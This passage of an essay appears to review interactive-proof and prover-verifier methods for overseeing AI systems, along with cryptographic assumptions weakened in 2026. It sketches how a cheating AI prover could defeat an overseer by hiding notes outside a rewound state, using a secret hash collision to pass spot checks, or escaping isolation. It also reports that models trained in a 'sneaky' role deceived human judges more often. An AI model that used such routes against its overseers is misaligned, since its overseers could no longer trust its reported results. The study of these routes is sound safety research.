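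Rewinding fails if the model can keep a note somewhere that the overseer does not restore, such as a file on another server. The cheating model could note that it called vertex 3 red, read the note after the restoration, and give the neighbouring vertex a different colour. It would then pass every round. An AI agent with internet access or a shared workspace has many places to leave such notes, so the overseer must block its access to those places or restore them too. A customer who uses a model over the internet can do neither, and must trust the company that runs it or rely on special hardware to enforce the rewinding.

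Guan and colleagues combine rewinding with spot checks. The model records the judge's answers and every step of the program, then encodes the record with an error-correcting code. The code spreads the information so widely that a false step affects many parts of the encoding, and the overseer can detect it by requesting a few symbols. Before each request, the overseer restores the model to the moment just after it fixed the encoding. The overseer then samples some of the recorded answers and puts those questions to the judge.

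The code can't expose a falsified answer from the judge in the same way. If the prover falsifies the judge's verdict on clause 613 but runs the rest of the program correctly, the record is consistent, and only the judge can identify the error. The computation therefore still has to be robust.

In return, the overseer does much less work than in the earlier protocols that withstand any prover. He processes the program once. After that, his work for each new input depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, but hardly at all on the length of the computation. The protocol needs no cryptographic assumptions. However, the analysis does not count the work of saving and restoring the model, and each restoration of a large model requires copying a lot of data.

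### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol with their digit classifier as the judge. The program gave the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the classifier's guesses matched it. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result (the soundness error) was at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

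The overseer asked the judge a median of about 76 questions, and this number hardly changed as the computation grew. At the largest size, running the program took about 840,000 times as many questions. The overseer needed few questions because these computations were very robust. In a typical case, about 31% of the answers could change without affecting the result, and the researchers could calculate this margin exactly. With a margin of 5%, achieving the same soundness error would take 555 questions.

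The savings in computing time were more modest. For the largest computations, the overseer needed 1.9 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time needed to run the program directly. Below about seven million views, running the program directly was faster. The prover needed about 60 times as long as a direct run. But the judge's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so each took less than a billionth of a second. With a judge who takes a minute to read a clause, the number of questions would matter far more than the computing time.

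A second experiment, which involved no judge, measured how much time the prover saves by using rewinding instead of cryptographic commitments. Flock is a recent system for proving that a computer has correctly evaluated a hash function on a large batch of inputs. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced its commitments with rewinding, and the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. For the largest batch, the prover's time fell from 19.8 seconds to 10.6.

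Some of this gain comes from not having to hash the proof or compute all of it in advance, and some comes from a lower security setting. The setting can be lower because a model on the overseer's own machine gets one attempt per run, and the overseer sees if it fails. A cheating prover in Flock can retry in private until it gets random challenges it can pass, so each try must be extremely unlikely to succeed.

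The digit experiment shows that the protocol is practical for computations that suit it. The researchers chose their 50 images partly because the computations on them were robust. The experiment shows little about how the protocol would work with people, who are less consistent than a classifier. The program also chose the views at random, so nobody was trying to mislead the classifier, whereas in a real contract the AI system would choose the wording of every clause the lawyer reads.

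If the human judge misreads a cleverly worded clause, spot checks cannot help, because they only compare the prover's record with what she says. The classifier named the right digit for 59.4% of random views. The protocol can prove which digit most of the classifier's guesses favoured, but the proof would be equally sound if most of those guesses were wrong.

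## Neural networks trained as provers and verifiers

A neural network trained on the lawyer's past verdicts could predict her next one and also learn to use help from a more capable network. If the more capable network generates arguments that a clause is acceptable, the first network can learn which arguments to accept and which questions to send back. The hope is that training will produce something like a proof system without anyone having to design the check.

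### Who has to move first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training neural networks as provers and verifiers. In one of its tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. By the end of training, the prover gives a location in the image and the verifier checks it. If the image has no plus, the prover gives the most convincing location it can find, and the verifier still answers "no".

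Training can be expected to lead to such a protocol only if the verifier must commit to its strategy first. Suppose half the images contain a plus, and the prover moves first. The verifier can then adapt to the prover's strategy, so any difference between the prover's messages for the two kinds of image helps the verifier reject images without a plus. Anil and colleagues set the prover's loss on each image at −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier accepts the image as containing a plus. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier can only guess, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the messages let the verifier accept 90% of the images with a plus and 10% of the others, the average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20. The prover therefore does best by conveying nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

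If the verifier moves first, it can commit to saying yes only when it finds a plus at the place the prover names. The prover's best response is then to name the right place when there is one. The verifier must also commit before it sees the image. Otherwise it could choose "always say yes" for an image with a plus and "always say no" for one without, and would never learn to check anything. Letting both sides choose at the same time isn't enough either. They can get stuck with a prover that sends nonsense and a verifier that ignores it, because neither can improve by changing alone.

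(In the three-colouring protocol, too, the verifier's rules for picking edges and accepting were fixed before the prover locked its boxes.)

The outcome of such a game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader chooses its best strategy, given that the follower will make its best reply. Anil and colleagues proved that, when the verifier leads and the input comes afterwards, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it forms a complete and sound protocol.

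### From an equilibrium to a proof system

Hammond and Adam-Day found that this result assumes a single message and a verifier that never accepts a false claim, which limits it to NP. If the verifier may sometimes err, the equilibria no longer match the valid protocols. In their counterexample, one input is much more common than the others. A verifier that minimises its average loss then accepts most of the time, because accepting is correct for the common input, and so it accepts false claims about rare inputs.

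They changed two things. The verifier can now ask questions over many rounds, and both losses depend on the worst case. Suppose the claim is that a program meets its specification. Let c be the highest probability, over all correct programs, that the verifier rejects one. Let s be the highest probability, over all faulty programs, that it accepts one. Then

verifier's loss = c + s

prover's loss = c − s

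The prover and verifier both gain when a correct program passes, but the prover also gains when a faulty one does. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if the problem has any valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier committing to its strategy first.

"Valid" here means only that c + s is below 1. A verifier that accepts everything has c = 0 and s = 1, so a valid verifier must do better than that. One that accepts correct programs at least 70% of the time and faulty ones at most 60% of the time would qualify. The overseer could bring both error rates near 1% by running this verifier about 500 times on the same program and accepting the program if more than 65% of the runs accept it.

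The theorem turns the design of a proof system into a search for an equilibrium. One way ordinary training falls short is that it minimises the average error, whereas c and s are defined by the worst case. If a verifier always accepts one particular faulty program out of 10,000 and is right about the rest, its average error is 0.01%. But s is 1, so the verifier has no soundness, because a dishonest prover can always submit that program.

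Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error is enough, such as when the verifier's error changes only gradually from one input to the next. Programs fit this condition poorly because a small edit can make a working program faulty. In their experiment, the median length of such edits was seven characters. Another option is to train an adversary to search for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, but then someone has to know the right answer for every input the adversary finds.

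The other difficulty is finding the equilibrium. The theory assumes that the prover makes its best possible reply to every verifier, but in training it makes the best reply it has found so far. Existing methods approximate the best possible reply by updating the prover faster than the verifier. At best, they guarantee that no small change to the prover's weights would help it, so a very different prover might still fool the verifier.

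### Graphs and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tried their protocol on 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices each. The verifier had to decide whether relabelling the vertices could turn one graph into the other. Its network was too shallow to tell many of the pairs apart, while the prover had a deeper one. The prover and verifier exchanged messages that named vertices.

When the verifier could ask questions, it learned to classify the pairs of graphs almost perfectly. The gain from having a prover was largest for verifiers that could not do the task alone. The single-message game, debate and a version with two provers brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day's explanation is that the task suits a simple method, in which the verifier picks a vertex in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. A verifier that cannot ask questions cannot use this method,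 and the method is harder to learn with two provers.

This is good evidence that training can discover a protocol, but nobody needs one for graphs this small, since a computer can try all of the roughly 40 million relabellings of 11 vertices.

The second experiment was closer to real oversight. It used APPS, a collection of Python programming problems with human solutions and test cases. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took one correct solution, had a language model add a subtle bug to a copy, and confirmed that the copy failed at least one test. The verifier and prover were two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o respectively. The verifier read a problem and a program, questioned the prover, and then accepted or rejected the program. The prover was told to argue for its assigned verdict whether or not it was correct. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day retrained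 each model on the exchanges in which it had earned its reward.

Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The question-and-answer protocol and its two-prover version did best, raising accuracy by about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced that number, and the two-prover version reduced it most.

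Part of the 11% probably comes from a weak baseline. The lone verifier began by rejecting too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose a lot. The accuracy of the protocols with provers changed little, so the advantage of having a prover must have shrunk.

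### Training a prover to leak less

To make their protocol zero-knowledge, Hammond and Adam-Day turned the definition into more players. They added a dishonest verifier, which tries to draw out exchanges that it could not have invented, and a simulator, which tries to imitate those exchanges without the prover. For a given claim, the leakage is

½ · Σ |Pr(real exchange is m) − Pr(simulated exchange is m)|

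where the sum runs over every possible exchange m. Suppose the dishonest verifier gets one exchange 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the simulator produces them 60% and 40% of the time. The leakage is then ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. Training rewards the dishonest verifier for raising this number on the worst claim, and the simulator and the prover for lowering it.

The prover must prioritize convincing the honest verifier over avoiding leaks. Otherwise it could avoid leaking information by sending the same message every time, which would prove nothing. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that an equilibrium of this larger game is a zero-knowledge proof system, as long as such a system exists for the problem. On the graph task, measured leakage tended to fall as they increased the penalty for leaking.

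Hammond and Adam-Day expect that many AI systems will consult one another in the future, and they want a system to be able to answer without revealing private information or passing on dangerous capabilities. They also mention that such secrecy could help prevent model theft. In these cases, secrecy protects the prover's owner or the public but gives the overseer no extra assurance.

The leakage figure depends on the skill of the dishonest verifier and the simulator. A more skilful dishonest verifier might extract information that the trained one missed, so a low figure does not rule out leakage. A poor simulator inflates the figure by making harmless exchanges look like leaks.

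### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Other researchers have used the game mainly to make a model's answers easier to check. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. Between rounds, they retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

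The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, human judges with limited time became more accurate on the helpful solutions but less accurate on the sneaky ones. The training had made the model better at explaining its work and, in its sneaky role, better at deceiving people.

Making solutions easier to check lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. In an experiment with small models, the solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, while a single prover trained in the ordinary way got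 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extended the game to large images. Another model first describes each image as a set of concepts, the prover selects some of them, and the verifier classifies the image from that selection alone. This method performed better than versions of the game that work directly on pixels.

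### Which provers the verifier can withstand

The soundness of a classical proof holds against every possible prover, whereas the evidence for a learned verifier comes only from the provers it was trained against and perhaps a few attacks that researchers tried afterwards. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that cover every prover strategy from guarantees about average error over a range of tasks, and describes prover-verifier games as mainly a training method.

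Suppose the overseer trains a verifier on the lawyer's past verdicts, and the prover learns to support each clause by quoting the words that cap the company's liability. The verifier learns to look for those words and check that the quotation is accurate. This works well until a more capable prover writes a contract in which clause 40 caps the liability and clause 613 removes the cap. If no prover tried this in training, nothing taught the verifier to look for it, so it would accept the contract even though its training record was perfect.

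The order of moves makes this worse. The verifier must move first and stays fixed once the overseer deploys it, so any later model can adapt to it. In theory this does no harm, because the verifier is chosen to handle the best reply of any prover the game allows, but a trained verifier has been trained only against the replies its own opponents found.

Anil and colleagues tested for this weakness by freezing the trained verifier and optimising the prover's messages directly against it. The protocol still worked, but their tasks were simple. In Kim and Lee's second round, the model that tried to pass off wrong answers still found convincing false solutions, though it took longer than in the first round. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs has had limited success. They call a perfectly robust verifier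 unrealistic and tested theirs only against a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to what an honest prover would write.

The best reply to this objection is that an overseer does not face every conceivable prover. She chooses which model to question and knows its size, architecture and training. Kirchner and colleagues therefore define soundness only against provers from the same family as the helpful one, and ask whether one system can trust another of a known kind. When a stronger model arrives, its developers can train it in the sneaky role too and train the verifier further against it. The overseer can study her likeliest attacker in the laboratory, while a bank has to defend its website against attackers it knows nothing about.

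I find no flaw in the logic of this reply, but it depends on two things that get harder as models improve.

The verifier doesn't learn to catch tricks that the model never uses in training, so the model has to try as hard in the sneaky role as it would if it had reason to deceive the overseer. The developers also need correct labels for the stronger model's wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key for every mathematics problem. For contracts, the labels come from the lawyer, but she would miss the new tricks that matter most.

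Hammond and Adam-Day write that such methods are far from ready to enforce safety in complex applications, and that the strong theorems behind them do not apply to neural networks as they do to cryptography. They also warn that the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could be used on people. This worry is justified, since the human judges fell for more of the sneaky solutions.

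### A fixed verifier and a learned prover

The soundness problem does not arise if only the prover learns. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a "self-proving model" to satisfy a fixed verifier that a person has designed and proved sound.

Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 1,001 and 357 the answer is 7. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 5 and −14, for which

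5 × 1,001 − 14 × 357 = 7

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 7 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 1,001 and 357 must also divide the left side, which equals 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7. If the model's answer is 1, no pair of whole numbers will work, because the left side is always a multiple of 7. So no model can get a wrong answer accepted, however much computing power it has.

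Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. Without proofs, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. When they trained it on examples of answers with accepted proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. The best method was to include intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples, after which the model proved 96.0% of its answers.

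These percentages measure only how often the model proves its answer, averaged over random pairs of numbers, so they don't guarantee that it will succeed on the next pair. In the first version, the overseer would have rejected correct answers to more than a third of the questions but would never have accepted a wrong one. With a learned verifier, both kinds of error depend on training.

If an efficient program can produce the examples of accepted proofs, as for common divisors, the developers can run it. For harder problems, they can sometimes start from the answer, for instance by multiplying 89 and 97 to get a number whose factors they know. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn the habits of whoever constructed them instead of a general skill. Their method also needs a separate model for each task.

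The larger limitation is that somebody has to write the verifier, which the prover-verifier game was meant to avoid. Rewarding a model when a program accepts its work has since become a common way to train language models, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The program is often just a set of tests, which don't fully specify what counts as correct work. The guarantee for common divisors came from a theorem about the verifier, and training against a weaker check provides no such guarantee.

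## How much computing power the prover may have

The verifier for greatest common divisors is safe against any model, however powerful. But many protocols in everyday use are sound only if the prover cannot solve some mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A bank can reasonably assume this about a customer who logs in, but the assumption is riskier for an overseer checking an AI system that may be much better at mathematics than she is.

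Soundness depends on how much computing power a cheating prover has, and completeness on whether an honest prover has enough to do its work. Proofs are sound even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, while arguments are sound only against efficient ones. Neither definition limits the honest prover's work.

Sum-check is sound against every prover, however much computing power it has. But an honest prover has to compute the true sums, and with 100 variables, a machine that added a billion billion terms per second would need about 40,000 years. Unless the formula has some structure that allows a shortcut, no AI system could play the honest prover, so the protocol would be useless to an overseer.

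An overseer wants a protocol that an honest prover can run on an ordinary machine and that a dishonest prover cannot cheat, even with unlimited computing power. The GKR protocol meets both requirements. Guan and colleagues do better for robust computations. Their honest prover's time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the computation, and a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power gets a false result accepted in one run with probability at most 1/3. The chance that it succeeds in all of 26 runs is below one in a trillion.

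### Two kinds of locked box

In the three-colouring protocol, whether a very powerful prover can cheat depends on how it makes its boxes. The small numbers from Schnorr's protocol, in which 2⁷ leaves remainder 13 on division by 23, are enough to build both boxes that let such a prover cheat and boxes that don't. Suppose neither party knows the exponent 7, as would be the case if the numbers were hundreds of digits long. Let m be the number of a vertex's colour (1, 2 or 3), and let r be a random number from 0 to 10. All results below are remainders on division by 23.

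One way to lock up the colour is to send the single number

2ʳ · 13ᵐ

For colour 1 and r = 3 this is 8 × 13 = 104, which leaves 12. To open the box, the prover reveals m and r, and the verifier repeats the calculation. Colour 2 with r = 7 (2⁷ · 13²) and colour 3 with r = 0 (2⁰ · 13³) also leave 12. The box is equally compatible with all three colours, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the colour from it. But a prover that knows 2⁷ leaves 13 can work out all three values of r and open the box as whichever colour it likes.

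The other way is to send two numbers,

2ʳ and 13ʳ · 2ᵐ

For colour 1 and r = 3, these two numbers are 8 and 12 × 2 = 24, which leaves 1 after division by 23. Only r = 3 gives 8, and once r is fixed, only colour 1 gives 1, so no prover can open this box as another colour, however much it can compute. The verifier could cheat, though. If it knows that 13 is 2⁷, it can calculate 13³ as 8⁷ without being told r, and then work out the colour.

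Cryptographers call the single-number box perfectly hiding and the two-number box perfectly binding. No box can be both, because a sufficiently powerful prover can work out how to open a box as any colour compatible with it, and if only one colour is compatible, a sufficiently powerful verifier can work out which.

With two-number boxes, the three-colouring protocol is a proof in the strict sense. A prover with unlimited power still has to put a colour in each box, the hub and ring still have no three-colouring, and the verifier still picks a bad edge at least one time in ten. Only secrecy depends on the hard problem. With single-number boxes the colouring stays secret for ever, but an AI system that can find the exponent passes every round without having a colouring at all. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore do not, as such, need a prover of limited power. (They do need some limit on one of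 the parties. In 1987 Lance Fortnow proved a result that rules out protocols for three-colouring with perfect secrecy and soundness against every prover, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.)

Two-number boxes suit oversight because only the overseer, the weaker party, has to be unable to solve the hard problem. Their drawback is that the contents must stay hidden for as long as anyone cares about them, whereas the box needs to stay binding only until the round is over. The employer who must not see the medical records could store the boxes and ask next year's AI system to open them. The US National Security Agency has the same worry about ordinary encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

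### Why short proofs need a limited prover

Running the three-colouring protocol on a network with a million edges would take ten million rounds or more, and the prover would have to send boxes for every vertex in each round. The systems now in use, mostly on blockchains, compress the evidence for a computation of many millions of steps into a file of a few hundred kilobytes or less, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second. They are called SNARGs, short for succinct non-interactive arguments. They are arguments rather than proofs because a strict proof could not generally be so short.

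In the 1990s, Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad explained why. Suppose a prover and verifier discuss whether a graph with a million vertices has a three-colouring, the verifier's random choices are public, and their conversation takes 100 bits. There are only about 2¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, so a computer could in principle go through them all and calculate the best chance any prover has of being accepted. If the protocol is sound against every prover, that chance reveals whether a colouring exists. The search would take too long to carry out, but it would still be vastly shorter than any known method of deciding the question for a graph of that size, and few theorists believe such a shortcut exists.

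For an argument, the computer cannot use the same search to determine whether a claim is true, because it would find conversations that the verifier would accept even if the claim were false. An argument is sound because no efficient prover can find those conversations.

(The limit on length applies to claims with a hidden or very long witness. When the claim is just that a known circuit gives a certain output, GKR can offer a cheap check that is sound against any prover, as long as the circuit is not too deep.)

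### What a hash collision would allow

Many SNARGs use the same hash tree as the spot checks of a single prover. The prover hashes every entry of a long record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one 256-bit string, the root, is left. To reveal one entry out of a million, the prover sends that entry and 20 hashes from the tree, and the verifier recalculates the hashes on the path up to the root.

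The tree is binding only if the prover cannot find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible inputs than outputs. Finding one in a good 256-bit hash function by random search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

Now suppose that an AI system knows a much faster method, and return to the computation that uses 10,000 judgements and tolerates errors in up to 5% of them. The program ought to reject. The system prepares two records, one with the judge's true answers and the other with enough false answers to make the program accept. It adds random padding to both and uses its method to choose the padding so that the two trees have the same root. It sends this root to the overseer, and the check proceeds as usual:

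1. The overseer asks for a proof that the program accepts if the judge's answers are the ones in the record. The system proves this from the false record. The proof contains no mistake, because a record with this root really does make the program accept.
2. The overseer picks 90 entries at random and asks the system to open them. It opens them from the true record, and all 90 agree with the judge.

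These checks would almost certainly have exposed the false record if not for the collision, which would hide it even from a comparison of all 10,000 entries with the judge. The perfectly binding box rules out this attack, but it cannot make the evidence short, because a box that fixes a million entries beyond doubt must carry at least as much information as the entries do.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

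A SNARG is also non-interactive. In protocols where the verifier sends only random challenges, the prover can generate them itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed this in 1986. In Schnorr's protocol, the prover would hash its first message, 16, together with the claim x = 13, and use the result as the challenge. The prover cannot pick a convenient challenge, because any change to the first message changes the hash unpredictably. The hash must include the claim because otherwise a cheat could fix the first message and the answer, compute the challenge, and then solve for an x that fits.

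The finished file can convince anybody, unlike the transcript of an interactive zero-knowledge proof, but a cheating prover can now retry in private, as with Flock. A trick that works once in 2⁴⁰ attempts would take about 18 minutes to succeed on a machine that makes a billion attempts a second. Even a protocol that was sound against every prover becomes an argument when a hash replaces the verifier, because a prover with unlimited time can keep trying until it gets challenges it can answer.

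Designers respond by making each attempt so unlikely to succeed that a cheating prover would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The hash function may still be a poor substitute for random questions. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed a secure interactive protocol that becomes insecure whichever hash function replaces the verifier, though their example was artificial. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found that some non-interactive proof systems accept false statements.

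### What AI systems undermined in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose conditions each involve at most three variables. It held that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every such formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

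2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If, for illustration, logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is 1, the exponent is n at 65,536 variables, three quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ and half of n at 2²⁵⁶.

This is why the refutation does not lead to hash collisions. An attacker can translate "this input has that hash" into a formula for the new algorithms to solve, but each step of the hash function adds variables, and a standard 256-bit function needs tens of thousands. With 65,536 variables and a constant of 1, the algorithms would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ for guessing inputs at random. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest formulas of each size, whereas cryptography depends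 on particular problems being hard for randomly chosen keys.

The refutation affects the theory of algorithms more, because hundreds of results there assumed the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, under a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. Under this assumption, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. The faster algorithms also do not help with every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems where the chosen vertices must form one connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula takes about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the speedup.

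Faster algorithms are, if anything, an advantage for sum-check. The new ones count the satisfying choices, which is close to what an honest prover has to do. They don't help a cheating prover, because sum-check's soundness doesn't depend on counting being hard.

The elliptic-curve result that Guan and colleagues cite comes nearer to systems in use. An elliptic curve is a set of points with an arithmetic much like that of the powers of 2 above, and both Schnorr's protocol and the single-number box work on it. Designers prefer curves because finding the exponent seemed to take exponential time there, so keys can be short. On a curve of b bits, the best general methods needed about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256, a standard curve of 256 bits. At the end of October, the cryptographers Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum published an algorithm that builds on the refutation of the Exponential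 Time Hypothesis. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, gives its expected running time as

2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

If the hidden constant were 1, this would take about 2¹⁵² steps for P-256, more than the old method, and the new method would be faster only above 65,536 bits. The true constant could be smaller or larger. The Bochum researchers don't give an actual number of steps for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key. Their result undermines the belief that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the key, but it does not by itself allow anyone to open a single-number box on P-256 in two ways.

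On 2 December the National Security Agency advised operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the advisory's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already required larger curves, which would explain the list without any new attack.

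Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

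The exemption of the NIST standards is also evidence about the security of argument systems. One of the standards, a method of signing documents called ML-DSA, hashes each document before signing it. Anyone who could find collisions in that hash function could transfer a signature from one document to another, so the discoveries presumably do not include a way to find such collisions. This is no guarantee for the newer hash functions that some proof systems use because they take little computation inside a proof. An overseer whose argument system relies on elliptic curves has more reason to worry, and she cannot tell from the statement whether her curve is among the affected algorithms.

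### Stronger assumptions, or none

The obvious reply is to change the assumption. Hash trees do not depend on elliptic curves, and cryptographers expect a good hash function to withstand quantum computers too. Another option is lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is hard to find a lattice point given only a position near it. ML-DSA and NIST's standard for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, rest on problems of this type, and researchers have also built commitments and proof systems on them.

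AI also produced an attack on lattices that season. The results Anthropic shared in November include a quantum algorithm for some problems on the structured lattices behind the NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking those standards. It would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already hopelessly impractical. But the result means longer keys add much less protection against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve. Anthropic reported no progress in attacking any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer, and it found evidence in favour of unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

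Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argues that a weaker assumption is not the same as a broken system, and the lattice case supports this. The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, whom she quotes, draws the more demanding lesson that researchers should put considerable resources into attacking the present assumptions and finding more robust ones. There was already some reason to do this in the summer. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude models had found weaknesses in post-quantum candidates and in reduced versions of AES, the standard cipher, though not in any system in use.

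The review group encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. An overseer can likewise ask for two arguments for the same claim, one built on hash functions and the other on lattices, and accept only if both pass, so a cheating prover has to break both. How much this helps depends on whether the failures are independent, and an AI system that can break one assumption is more likely than anyone else to break the other. The combination weakens secrecy, because anyone who breaks the hiding in either argument learns the witness.

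The other reply is to use no cryptography. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson showed that two provers who cannot communicate can give zero-knowledge proofs of every claim in NP without any unproved assumption. For three-colouring, an overseer could run two copies of a model on separate machines, after letting them agree on a shuffled colouring. She asks one copy for the colour of a vertex, and asks the other about either the same vertex, where the answers must match, or a neighbour, where they must differ. Unlimited computing power does not help the copies cheat as long as neither can find out what she asked the other.

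Rewinding a single model achieves much the same effect at lower cost. Guan and colleagues show that if a rewinding overseer asks the model q questions and accepts a false claim with probability ε, a version with two provers can do the job with an error of

1 − (1 − ε)/q

With 100 questions and a negligible ε, one run with two provers catches cheating about 1% of the time. The overseer would need about 460 runs to catch it with 99% probability.

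Guan and colleagues cite the October results as a reason to doubt that relying on cryptographic assumptions is prudent when overseeing AI. Their alternative also rests on an assumption, that the model cannot leave itself messages or communicate with the other copy, and an AI system that can break a hash function may also be good at escaping a sealed machine. Replacing the cryptographic assumption with this one still seems worthwhile for an overseer who controls the hardware. She can cut the network connection, test the isolation and monitor it during the run, but no test can rule out an undiscovered algorithm that breaks the cryptography. A customer who receives a proof over the internet cannot isolate the model, and so needs the cryptography.

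### If the prover finds the weakness first

Limiting the prover's computing power can give an overseer false confidence, because it only rules out brute force. If she runs the model herself, she knows roughly how many operations it can perform in an hour, and the number is far below 2¹²⁸. But an argument must be sound against every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has discovered, and an AI system could cheat by finding one of them. For a fixed hash function, there is a two-line program that prints a collision at once, because some pair of inputs collides and a program could contain it. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway pointed out in 2006 that the function is protected by human ignorance of any such program. That protection is not enough when the prover is an AI system, which might find a collision that no human knows.

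Two precautions make a secret method for finding hash collisions harder to use. The overseer can choose a fresh random string at the start of each check and require the prover to include it in every hash, so that collisions found earlier can't be used. She can also set a short deadline, since the commitment only has to hold until she has finished asking questions. These precautions help if the method takes weeks to find a collision, but not if it takes seconds.

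She can also use her own AI systems to look for the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI test what their models can do in cryptography before release, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The 2026 weaknesses are good evidence that this works when researchers ask a model to look for weaknesses and it reports what it finds. They are much weaker evidence about a model that comes across a shortcut during other work and has a reason to keep quiet. She would then have to test that model, or one at least as able, and a failure to find anything could mean either that no weakness exists or that the model did not try.

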